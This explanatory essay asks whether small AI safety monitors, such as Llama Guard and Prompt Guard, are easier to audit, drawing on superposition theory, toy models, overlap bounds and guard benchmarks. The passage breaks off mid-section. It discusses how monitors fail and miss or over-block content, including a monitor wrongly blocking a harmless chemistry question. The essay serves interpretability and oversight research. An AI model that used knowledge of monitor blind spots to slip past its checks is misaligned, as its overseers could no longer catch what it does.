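# Are smaller safety monitors easier to interpret? Superposition and the auditing of compact classifiers

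## What is a compact safety monitor, and what would explaining its decision involve?

A safety monitor is a program that checks the text going into or coming out of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and decides whether to allow or block it. Developers usually train the monitor separately from the language model. Because it has to run on every message, they want it to use little compute, which in practice means making it small. A compact monitor is a small model trained only for this task.

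Suppose a chemistry student asks, "Why does mixing bleach with ammonia give off a toxic gas, and how much of it is dangerous?" Any teacher would answer, but a monitor might well block the question because it mentions a poison and asks for a quantity. If the student asks why it was blocked, somebody at the company has to find out.

A small monitor's decisions may not be easier to explain, although people often assume they are because there is less of the monitor to inspect. A narrow network may have to store its concepts in overlapping form. Understanding why that would matter requires knowing how the monitor gets from the text to a verdict.

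### From text to verdict

The monitor first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The number of entries in each vector is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an adjustment to each vector and adds it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). After any layer, each vector is therefore its starting value plus all the adjustments so far. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and another component transforms the information at each position separately. By the end, the vector at "gas" reflects the whole question as well as the word itself.

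To classify a whole text, a monitor must reduce its token vectors to a single vector. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes each step from token vectors to verdict for its monitor, LEG. LEG takes a weighted average of the token vectors, using weights learned in training. Its last layer multiplies that average by two sets of learned weights, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and converts the two totals into probabilities. Monitors adapted from chat-style models tend to skip the averaging. According to *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses the vector at the last token to compute one score for the word "safe" and one for "unsafe", then converts these scores into a probability of harm.

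Either way, the operator gets a single number and compares it with a threshold. If the bleach question scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.5, the monitor blocks it. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.7, the same question passes, though nothing inside the monitor has changed.

The score does not explain the monitor's decision. Lee and colleagues report an example from two versions of Llama Guard 3. A user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in *Hitman*, a video game, and receives an answer about closets and dumpsters. The version with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) labels the exchange harmful, while the 8-billion version correctly labels it safe. The smaller monitor may have responded to the mention of a body without taking the game into account, but the two scores cannot confirm this.

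### Three kinds of monitor

The smallest standalone monitors are encoder classifiers. An encoder reads the whole text at once, so each token's vector can draw on the words after it as well as before, and it outputs labels rather than prose. Meta's 2025 model card *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* covers two, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both flag only text that tries to override a model's instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. A "safety" monitor may therefore not check for harm at all, and these two are not designed to assess the bleach question.

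The parameter counts in the monitors' names are a poor guide to width, which is what the objection to small monitors is about. They also leave out the table that turns tokens into vectors. Microsoft's *DeBERTaV3* card lists the base model of the 22-million monitor as having 12 layers, a width of 384 and another 48 million parameters in that table. For the base of the 86-million monitor, Microsoft lists 12 layers, a width of 768 and a table of 190 million parameters. The larger monitor therefore has about four times the parameters in its layers but only twice the width.

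Other encoders do judge harmful content. LEG comes in versions of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters, the smallest built on the same 384-wide base as Meta's. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has 0.3 billion parameters. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) release variants of *Opir* with under 100 million. One of their stated aims is to separate harmless text on sensitive subjects from covertly harmful text, which is the student's problem.

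A second approach takes an existing language model, typically of one to several billion parameters, and trains it further to act as a judge. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and has a middle label, "controversial", that might reasonably apply to the bleach question. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2025) is a 4-billion-parameter monitor made from Google's Gemma 3, with an optional mode that writes out reasoning. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter monitor that accepts a plain-language policy at run time, so an operator can change the rules without retraining it. "Compact" is a relative term. Shieldstral is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest LEG, but well below the top of the 7-to-27-billion range that Zaratiana and colleagues give for leading generative monitors.

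The third option uses no separate model. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on another model's activations, which are the vectors that model produces as it runs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues train probes on the model they want to protect and compare them with standalone classifiers and with a copy of the model with only its last layers retrained. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the vector it reads, plus a constant. If the vector had 5,000 numbers (an invented figure; Anthropic keeps the real one confidential), the probe would have 5,001 learned numbers.

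Counting only its own parameters, a probe is the smallest monitor of all. But all its inputs come from the large model, so its decision basis (the internal features and weights that produced the verdict) includes those of that model. An auditor who understands the probe's 5,001 parameters understands only the last step of the decision.

Compact monitors are often weak evaluators, meaning judges less capable than the system they judge, but a small monitor is not necessarily a weak one. Islam and Surdeanu report that their 304-million-parameter version scored 87.5 on AEGIS2.0, a public set of labelled prompts, against 86.8 for an 8-billion-parameter guard. The score, F1, runs to 100 and penalises both missed harms and false alarms. On another set, WildGuardMix, Lee and colleagues measured 67 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard and 71 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger guards score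 higher in some comparisons but not in others, and none of these figures compares a monitor with the model it protects.

### What the numbers in a vector stand for

Suppose the bleach question has reached the end of a monitor 384 wide, where it is represented by 384 numbers. Each number is the activation of one neuron, a single unit of the network. A property of the text that the network represents internally is called a feature. It would be convenient if each feature had its own neuron, so that one number represented "names a household chemical" and another represented "asks for instructions".

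Language models mostly do not have one neuron for each concept. Barez and colleagues review research on polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers have therefore turned from single neurons to directions, which are fixed patterns across many of the numbers in a vector. A feature can be present in a vector without having its own number, roughly as a computer screen can show orange by mixing its red, green and blue channels.

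A screen's three colour channels can display far more than three nameable colours, but those colours overlap, so a detector for red will respond partly to orange. In superposition, a network similarly stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Interference is the false signal that one feature gives to another because of this overlap. To take an invented example, a monitor's feature for "toxic gas" might faintly register as one for "intends harm". How much interference a given width makes unavoidable is a question of geometry.

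Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, but it is not settled. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis in large language models, and cite work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. All of this evidence comes from toy models and general language models, so applying it to safety monitors is an inference.

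Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate overlapping features. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many candidate features, only a few of which can be active for any one text. It might turn the 384 numbers into several thousand candidates. A person then reads the texts that activate each candidate and tries to name it. Barez and colleagues caution that many features found this way may play no causal part in what the model does, so naming a feature may not explain the model's behavior.

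Probes are tools for this research as well as for monitoring. A researcher picks a property in advance, such as "the writer is a student", and trains a probe to detect it from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the monitor may not use it.

### Four things "interpretable" can mean

A monitor can be interpretable in at least four senses, and having one does not bring the others along.

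None of the monitors described here is close to small enough for a person to follow every part. Reading one parameter per second without stopping would take about eight and a half months for 22 million parameters and some 127 years for 4 billion. A person could follow a single step, though. The last layer of the smallest LEG has 770 learned numbers, so an engineer could print its whole calculation for the bleach question, showing how far each entry in the layer's input pushed the result towards "safe" or "unsafe". The printout would be complete and correct, but it wouldn't help the student understand the decision, because nobody knows what any given entry, such as entry 217, represents.

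A monitor can be hard to interpret because it lacks parts that each mean one thing. If the feature "names a toxic gas" had a direction that no other feature interfered with, an auditor could find how much it contributed to the score. Overlap between features makes that contribution hard to isolate, even when the arithmetic is trivial. Conversely, an auditor could understand any part of a monitor with a million separate, well-named features, but there would be too many to read them all.

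A faithful explanation of one verdict names what caused it, so changing the named causes changes the verdict as predicted. Suppose the operator tells the student that the monitor blocked the question because it asked for a quantity. The operator can test this by deleting "and how much of it is dangerous" and running the monitor again. If the monitor still blocks the question, the explanation was wrong, however sensible it sounded. The same test applies to reasons that a monitor writes out itself.

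LEG is one of the few monitors built with such a test in mind. Alongside its verdict, it labels the words that supposedly justify it. Islam and Surdeanu checked these labels by masking the words LEG had most confidently marked unsafe. For the 86-million version, trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, masking one word lowered the F1 score from 86.5 to 66.7, and masking three lowered it to 40.4, so those words mattered a good deal. On WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered the score only from 87.1 to 77.0. The monitor evidently still caught most harmful prompts without those words, so they were at best part of the cause. Both results are also averages over a test set, so they don't show whether the highlighted words explain the decision on the student's one question.

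Even a faithful list of the words that influenced a monitor's decision doesn't fully explain it. Barez and colleagues note that methods for scoring each input's influence show which parts of a text mattered, but not how the model used them. For example, if masking "toxic" reverses the verdict, the monitor may have detected either a question about a hazard or a wish to create one.

In the most demanding sense, an explanation is a complete list of what the monitor can react to, including things that no test has yet triggered. The list would show, for example, whether "for my homework" lowers the score or spelling mistakes raise it. Explaining the monitor's decision on one question cannot settle that. Some entries may also be impossible to write down, since Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but that have no natural description in human terms.

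### What different audits need

Having few parts helps the people accountable for a monitor only if it makes the meanings, the explanation or the list easier to obtain, and whether it does is disputed.

A human reviewer handling the student's appeal can reverse the block without an explanation, by reading the question and seeing that it is harmless. An explanation becomes necessary when the student is owed a reason, or when the operator wants to know whether the rule or the monitor was at fault. Islam and Surdeanu similarly argue that reviewers may need to see the rationale behind a block to check it against an organisation's policy or the law. These purposes require a faithful explanation of one verdict, in terms that a policy also uses. A verbal explanation may be enough. A reviewer can act on "It reacted to 'toxic' and 'how much'" without an explanation of the rest of the monitor.

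An incident review starts from a failure with consequences. For example, the monitor may have allowed a real request for help gassing someone because it was phrased as coursework. The reviewers need a faithful explanation of that verdict, and an "allow" is harder to explain than a "block" because they are looking for something the monitor failed to register. Masking the words it labelled unsafe doesn't help if it labelled none. The reviewers also need to know which other messages the monitor would allow for the same reason, so they want parts of the model that each represent one thing. If "sounds like coursework" is a distinct feature that lowers the score, they can search the logs for other texts that activate it. If the direction they found also carries three unrelated features, the search will also return texts that have nothing to do with coursework.

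Before deployment there is no verdict to explain, so an auditor has to predict what the monitor will do with texts nobody has written yet. Only the complete list would really suffice for that. Auditors usually rely on testing instead, but Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests of any model can confirm that a capability is present and cannot verify that it is absent. For example, an auditor could put ten thousand chemistry questions to the monitor, find every verdict sensible, and still not know whether some phrasing in the next question would get a real request for poison through. Examining the monitor's internal workings could in principle close this gap. However, Barez and colleagues add that such analyses are often incomplete in practice, and that it is hard to tell whether a mechanism someone has found is the only one at work.

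## Why might a smaller, weaker evaluator be easier to understand?

The simplest argument for small monitors is that an auditor who has found one mechanism behind a verdict may have missed others, and a smaller network has fewer parts where another could go unnoticed. The base of Meta's 22-million-parameter monitor has 12 layers and a width of 384, so its layers output 4,608 numbers per token. An auditor who spent five minutes on each, reading the texts that raise or lower it, would finish in about ten working weeks. For a hypothetical large model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000, the same job would take about forty years.

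A monitor with fewer weights and layers is easier to interpret in two of the four senses. It is easier to follow every part, and easier to list everything the monitor can react to, because a complete list requires examining every part. Having fewer parts doesn't make the meaning of each one clearer. If most of the 4,608 numbers respond to several unrelated things, most of the descriptions produced in ten weeks of work will be muddled.

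A monitor also has a narrower job. A chatbot has to explain the chemistry of bleach, translate the explanation and turn it into a poem on request, while the monitor only has to decide whether the question is safe. A network with less to do may need fewer features, and if it needs few enough, each could have its own direction. Of the arguments for small monitors, this one bears most directly on whether each part means one thing. But it depends on the task rather than the model's size, since a developer could train a large model for the same narrow job. The job may also not be very narrow. To clear the student's question, the monitor must distinguish curiosity from intent, and to clear the *Hitman* question it must recognize *Hitman* as a game. Monitors that accept a policy at run time have an even broader job. Shieldstral is one, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes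 two more, with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

The clearest advantage of a small monitor is that it takes less computation to run. Computation grows roughly in proportion to a model's parameters, so an auditor can get about 360 verdicts from a 22-million-parameter monitor with the computation an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs for one. The student's question has 18 words, so deleting each word and each pair of words in turn takes 171 runs. Trying every possible combination takes about 262,000, which is feasible on the smallest monitors. This helps the auditor explain a single verdict faithfully, because they can test many candidate causes instead of settling for the first plausible one.

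A smaller monitor's internals also take less computation to analyze. Anthropic (2024) noted that training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on larger models can take a lot of computation. For a 12-layer monitor, an auditor might be able to train one for every layer and look for parts with a single meaning throughout the network. However, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* reports that replacing the activations at one layer of a general language model with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing features from layer to layer requires several SAEs at once, which may degrade performance further, so the auditor could end up with a full account of a network that no longer behaves like the monitor.

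Finally, a small monitor may have fewer layers between text and verdict. Each layer can alter what earlier layers produced. If we count routes only by which layers alter a signal, 12 layers allow 4,096 routes and 24 allow nearly 17 million. Having fewer layers should make a single verdict easier to trace, which again helps with faithful explanation.

However, a smaller monitor doesn't always have a shorter chain. Meta's two monitors, for example, differ in width but have the same number of layers, so the smaller one has less room for concepts and a chain that is just as long. Monitors that write out their reasoning, as NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter one can, also have chains much longer than their number of layers, because each word takes another pass through the network.

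### The older idea that simple models are transparent

People made similar claims about simple models well before anyone built monitors for chatbots. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned the common view that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable while deep networks are not. He separated three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that training will reach a unique solution.

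Size matters most for simulatability, where Lipton noted that it can mean either the size of the whole model or the amount of computation behind one prediction. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, may have thousands of branches, but each prediction follows a single path. The argument from fewer weights concerns the size of the whole model, while the argument from shorter chains concerns the computation behind one prediction. The distinction makes little difference for a typical encoder monitor, because the monitor runs every layer on every text.

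Lipton also argued that no family of models is inherently transparent. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. His standard was whether a person could work through the model's calculations in a reasonable time. He wrote that people might disagree about what counts as reasonable, but only by several orders of magnitude, given the limits of human cognition. A compact monitor with 22 million parameters is well beyond that limit, whether it is a thousand calculations or a hundred thousand.

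Decomposability requires inputs that a person can interpret, so Lipton did not count some models with heavily engineered or anonymous inputs as decomposable. Linear probes, the smallest monitors, fail this test despite their simplicity because their inputs are unnamed numbers from inside a large model.

Lipton's categories are still in use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of the field, adopted them and gave complexity "a dominant place" in simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable, though it still calls interpretability ill-defined. It is reasonable to assume that simple models are transparent when they are shallow trees or short formulas, but compact monitors are simple only compared with much larger language models.

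### Do people use simple models better?

Being able to follow a model may not help people catch its mistakes, even when the model is very simple. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and only some could see its weights. All of them got the same rounded predictions for the typical apartments, so differences in their behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

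The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of 12 apartments, participants who had a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001), and those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the worst. Simplicity helped, but showing the weights of a model that was only slightly complicated seems to have been worse than hiding them.

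Understanding the simple model didn't change how people used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely people followed the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one (p = 0.5). They also showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results.

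The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between participants who could see the weights and those who couldn't essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

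A reviewer handling the student's appeal has a similar task, since they must notice when the monitor is wrong. On this evidence, the reviewer might do better to judge the question before seeing the monitor's score or any explanation of it. However, the participants were laypeople using a model with at most eight inputs, and none of them were trying to understand a neural network. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), a later study with human subjects, also found mixed results. People did best with the simplest method of explanation, but the number of features had no detectable effect on whether they could identify the more accurate model.

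### Olah's curve

Small networks may instead be harder to understand than larger ones. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, proposed that interpretability falls and then rises as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described this idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah called the post "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

In Olah's account, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and instead use "confused concepts" that only roughly match them. Still stronger models have enough capacity for the right concepts, so they are easier to understand again. Olah expected models to keep getting clearer until about human-level performance, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become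 increasingly alien.

A compact monitor could easily fall in the dip, too complicated for a person to follow but too limited to form clean concepts. If it has no room for "intends to hurt someone", it might rely instead on something like "mentions a poison and asks for a quantity". That substitute would give the right verdict on many texts but the wrong one on the student's question. An auditor might find the substitute, but would then have to explain why the monitor blocked the question in terms that appear in no policy.

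The evidence in Hubinger's post is thin. The post makes only one specific comparison, between the image classifiers InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Olah found InceptionV1, the more capable of the two, easier to interpret, but it has only about a tenth as many parameters as AlexNet. At most, the example suggests that more capable networks are easier to interpret, and a small network can be the more capable one.

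Daniel Filan doubted even that in a later review under Hubinger's post. He wrote that image classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to be confident of this without knowing how the network builds them. Clear concepts may also be hard to recover, since people have plenty and neuroscientists can't simply read them off the brain's wiring. Filan added that Olah's team had since made progress by manually inspecting all the weights and neurons, but he did not expect this to scale. I think that objection is a decent argument for small monitors, since exhaustive inspection is most practical on a small network.

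Weakness might also help. Hubinger expects auditing tools to work as long as a model isn't actively trying to deceive them, and a weak model is presumably worse at deception.

### Larger models of equal capability

Olah's curve doesn't show whether the larger of two equally capable models is easier to interpret, and participants in an online forum have argued about this without settling it. One had heard that more interpretability techniques work on bigger, smarter language models, presumably because their representations have more structure. Another would "weakly bet" that larger models are harder to interpret, even setting aside their additional abilities. A third suggested that the larger of two equally capable models would have less superposition and so be easier to interpret.

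The best argument on the other side came from a participant who pointed out that a wider network can add new features as well as spread out its existing ones. The number of directions that barely overlap grows exponentially with width, so a wider model has room for far more features, and they may be finer and more complicated. Extra width should therefore make a network easier to read if the network keeps roughly the same features and separates them. But if it adds new ones, the overlap may remain and the auditor has more to name. Equal capability makes the first outcome more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because two models can get the same scores using different features.

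The same participant thought interpretability works best on models in a middle range of capability. Models weaker than GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, may work too differently from people for human intuitions to be much use, while very capable models are expensive to study. All of this was informal opinion about general language models. It wasn't backed by measurements and didn't address safety monitors.

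### Small does not mean weak

Olah's curve is about capability, so placing a monitor on it requires knowing how capable the monitor is, and parameter counts are a poor guide to that. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 monitors on 79,331 English prompts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They mainly measured recall, the share of harmful prompts that a monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

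| Parameters | Monitor | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | PoliteGuard | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| 110 million | MetaHateBERT | 15.8 | 65.4 |
| 270 million | EthicalEye | 60.3 | 67.1 |
| 0.5 billion | DuoGuard | 63.6 | 76.1 |
| 2 billion | ShieldGemma | 45.5 | 82.2 |
| 3 billion | GuardReasoner | 51.1 | 74.0 |
| 4 billion | Qwen Guard | 84.0 | 68.8 |
| 7 billion | WildGuard | 73.8 | 72.9 |
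| 7 billion | MD-Judge | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| 8 billion | Nemotron Safety | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| 8 billion | Granite Guardian | 68.8 | 76.8 |
| 8 billion | DynaGuard | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| 12 billion | Llama Guard | 33.3 | 78.5 |
| 20 billion | GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9 | 80.7 |

The statistics reported by Harsh and colleagues don't support the "inverse correlation" they describe between size and performance. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of size is slightly positive, at 0.21, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Mid-sized monitors had the highest average recall, at 67% for the eight with 2 to 8 billion parameters, compared with about 50% for the four with under a billion and 29% for the two largest.

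The two largest models may simply be more reluctant to flag anything, as their high precision suggests. GPT-OSS Safeguard also judges content against a policy that the operator supplies, so its score may depend heavily on that policy. Qwen Guard ranks first only because the researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would cut the model's recall to 47% and put it tenth. About 85% of the prompts come from a single collection whose labels are based on automated toxicity scores. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that the field has no common standard for evaluating these models, so no single ranking should carry much weight.

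Some small monitors may be easy to explain because they do so little. EthicalEye caught 92% of the profane prompts in this benchmark but only 19% of the violent ones. If it mainly reacts to rude words, its verdicts would be easy to explain, but it would miss harmful requests that are politely worded, such as a request for poison.

Comparing two sizes of the same monitor avoids many of these problems. *BraveGuard* (2026) tests Qwen3Guard at 4 and 8 billion parameters on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The two versions scored about alike, both before and after further training for this job. A pair like this would be a good test of the forum dispute. If the larger version's concepts were further apart but its verdicts were equally good, that would be evidence that extra size makes a monitor easier to read.

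## How does limited width force features to overlap, and does more width relieve it?

Nobody has a complete list of a trained monitor's features, so researchers can't easily check whether extra width separates the existing features or adds new ones. They can check this in toy models, which are artificial networks whose features they define themselves. Most of the evidence here therefore comes from toy models and geometry. Some comes from general language models and small image classifiers, and none comes from safety monitors.

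### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers and then recover the original. The network's width is m. Each of the n numbers stands for one feature. For the bleach question, the entry for "names a household chemical" might be 0.9, the entry for "asks for a quantity" 0.7, and nearly all the others 0.

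The network does this in two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values and W is an m-by-n table of learned weights. Each column, Wᵢ, is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value, which gives the compressed vector h. To read a feature back, the network computes how far h points along that feature's direction and adds a learned constant from b. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero.

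Elhage and colleagues generated the feature values at random. Each feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the importance-weighted error, summed over examples and features:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a monitor, it would correspond to how much the feature helps the monitor reach correct verdicts.

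Overlap between features appears in WᵀW, a table with one row and one column per feature. The entry for features i and j is Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which measures how far one feature's direction points along the other's. With enough width, the table can have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so every feature is recovered unchanged. This is impossible when the number of features, n, is larger than the width, m. Some features must then be left out, or some off-diagonal entries must be nonzero, which means those features overlap.

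For a version of the network without ReLU, the loss behaves like this:

L ∼ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The second sum runs over pairs of different features. ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of a feature's direction, which is about 1 if the network stores the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The first term therefore falls as the network stores more features, and Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. The second term is interference, and it rises whenever two stored features overlap. Without ReLU, storing more than m features never lowers the loss, so the network stores only the m most important ones.

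ReLU makes some interference harmless, so one dimension can hold two features perfectly as long as they never appear together. Suppose a network has a width of 1 and two features, with W = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then h = 1 and the two readings are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both readings are correct. The same happens in reverse if only the second feature is active. But if both are active at full strength, they cancel, h = 0, and the network loses both.

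### Dropped, overlapped or given a dimension

Training can leave a feature out, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, or give it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues found that the feature's importance and rarity determine which of these happens.

In the two-feature network, both features are equally important and each is active with probability p. If the network drops one feature and always outputs its average value, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores the two in opposite directions, the expected loss is p²/3, because errors occur only when both are active. Overlapping therefore gives a lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. When p is 1%, the loss from overlapping is about a hundredth of the loss from dropping a feature.

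That boundary depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, overlapping is better only when the features are active less than 16% of the time. Above that, it is better to drop the second feature. If the second feature is instead ten times as important, the boundary is again 16%, but above it, it is better to drop the first. These figures compare fixed arrangements with no added constant in the overlapping one, so a trained network might do slightly better. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and rarity and saw the same three outcomes, with abrupt changes between them.

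They saw a similar progression with five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs and dropped the least important. At 90%, it stored all five at the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so one active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative constant in b can cancel this, and slightly larger weights restore the true reading.

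A dropped feature causes no interference, so a narrow monitor could have little overlap between its features because it lacks concepts it needs. It might have a clean direction for "names a poison" and none for "intends harm". An auditor would find that monitor easy to interpret, but the student would still get the wrong verdict.

Features that usually appear together can also merge. Elhage and colleagues found that when a network had room for only one of two correlated features, it stored their combination and lost the difference between them. If "names a poison" and "asks for a quantity" mostly occurred together in a monitor's training data, the monitor might learn one feature for both. This resembles the "confused concepts" that Olah expected in models of middling capability, and it shows how they could form, at least in toy models.

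Limited width doesn't always lead to overlap, though. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence. By their measure, reversing took about 12 features and sorting about 10. When the researchers reduced the width below that, the networks stopped working properly instead of packing their features closer together. The researchers think this is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features aren't rare enough to share dimensions. A monitor that is too narrow may likewise become less accurate without becoming harder to read.

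### How much overlap a given width makes unavoidable

Once a network stores more features than it has dimensions, geometry sets a minimum on how much they overlap. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by κ or more:

κ = √((n−m)/(m(n−1)))

This formula is known as the Welch bound (Welch, 1974). *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses it to predict how overlap changes with width.

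The bound comes from adding up the squares of all the entries in WᵀW. The n diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to n. Because WᵀW also has rank at most m, the squares of all its entries sum to at least n²/m, however the directions are arranged. The diagonal contributes n to that sum, so the other n(n−1) entries have an average square of at least (n²/m − n)/(n(n−1)), which simplifies to κ². The largest square is at least the average, so the largest overlap is at least κ in absolute value.

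Suppose, arbitrarily, that a monitor needs 50,000 features. At a width of 768, the base width of Meta's 86-million-parameter monitor, the minimum overlap κ is about 0.036. At 4,096, a common width for models with about 8 billion parameters, it is about 0.015. When there are far more features than dimensions, κ is close to 1/√m, where m is the width, so halving the minimum overlap takes four times the width.

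Real directions can overlap more than the bound. To meet it exactly, every pair must overlap by the same amount, and Liu and colleagues note that this is possible only if n is no larger than m(m+1)/2. Three directions in a plane meet the bound if they are 120° apart, with overlaps of 0.5. Five directions in a plane can't meet their bound of 0.61, and the most strongly overlapping pairs in the pentagon reach 0.81. At a width of 384 the limit is 73,920 features, so 50,000 would fall within it, but that doesn't guarantee that a suitable arrangement exists.

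Even overlaps as small as 0.036 add up, because each feature has 49,999 others to overlap with. The squared overlaps on an average feature total at least n/m − 1, which is about 64 at a width of 768 and 11 at a width of 4,096. Elhage and colleagues use the same sum in their toy models. They note that once it reaches 1, some group of other features can trigger a feature's reading as strongly as the feature itself. The sum is far above 1 at both widths. A network with this much overlap can work only because most features are absent from any one text.

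### From overlap to false signals

The accuracy of a feature's reading therefore depends heavily on how many features are active at once. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 features are active in one vector, each with a strength of 1, and "intends harm" is not among them. The reading for "intends harm" should be 0, but it is instead the sum of 50 small overlaps, some positive and some negative. If the directions are random, the square of each overlap averages 1/m, where m is the width, so the sum over k active features has a typical size of about √(k/m). With 50 active features, this is 0.26 at a width of 768 and 0.11 at a width of 4,096.

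Now suppose the network counts a feature as present whenever its reading is above 0.5. If we approximate the noise as a bell curve, we get the following results. The last column shows how many absent features would cross the threshold by mistake.

| Width | Features stored | Active at once | Minimum largest overlap (κ) | Typical noise | Chance that an absent feature reads above 0.5 | False readings per vector |
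|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.051 | 0.36 | 8.3% | about 4,100 |
| 768 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.036 | 0.26 | 2.5% | about 1,250 |
| 4,096 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.015 | 0.11 | 3 in a million | about 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 266,667 | 267 | 0.016 | 0.26 | 2.5% | about 6,700 |

Widening a monitor from 768 to 4,096 dimensions reduces the typical noise by a little more than half, but it makes a false reading about 8,000 times less likely. If the wider monitor kept the same features, they would be far easier to tell apart.

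The wider model loses that advantage in the last row, where it has 267 active features instead of 50. Both k/m and the chance of a false reading are then the same as at a width of 768. This would happen if the wider model stored 5.3 times as many features and each text activated the same share of them. Its auditor would have more false readings in total than an auditor of the narrower model, because more absent features could misfire.

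Extra width therefore helps if the number of features stays fixed, but not if it grows with the model. Noise depends on how many features are active at once. A wider model still has some advantage if that number grows more slowly than the width, but is worse off if it grows faster.

The percentages depend on several simplifications. Real features differ in strength, and their directions aren't random. Elhage and colleagues trained a network of width 10 on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. Training kept the features within each set almost perpendicular, so they barely interfered. If the same happens in trained monitors, the noise will be lower than in the table. A network can also remove some noise with ReLU and negative constants, and later layers may remove more. The figure of 3 in a million is especially rough because it relies on the extreme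 tail of the bell curve.

The bell curve is also misleading because it makes the errors look random. A trained monitor's directions are fixed, so if "toxic gas" points partly along "intends harm", every question about toxic gas raises the reading for harmful intent. The errors would recur on the same kinds of question and disproportionately affect chemistry students.

### Does the number of features grow with width?

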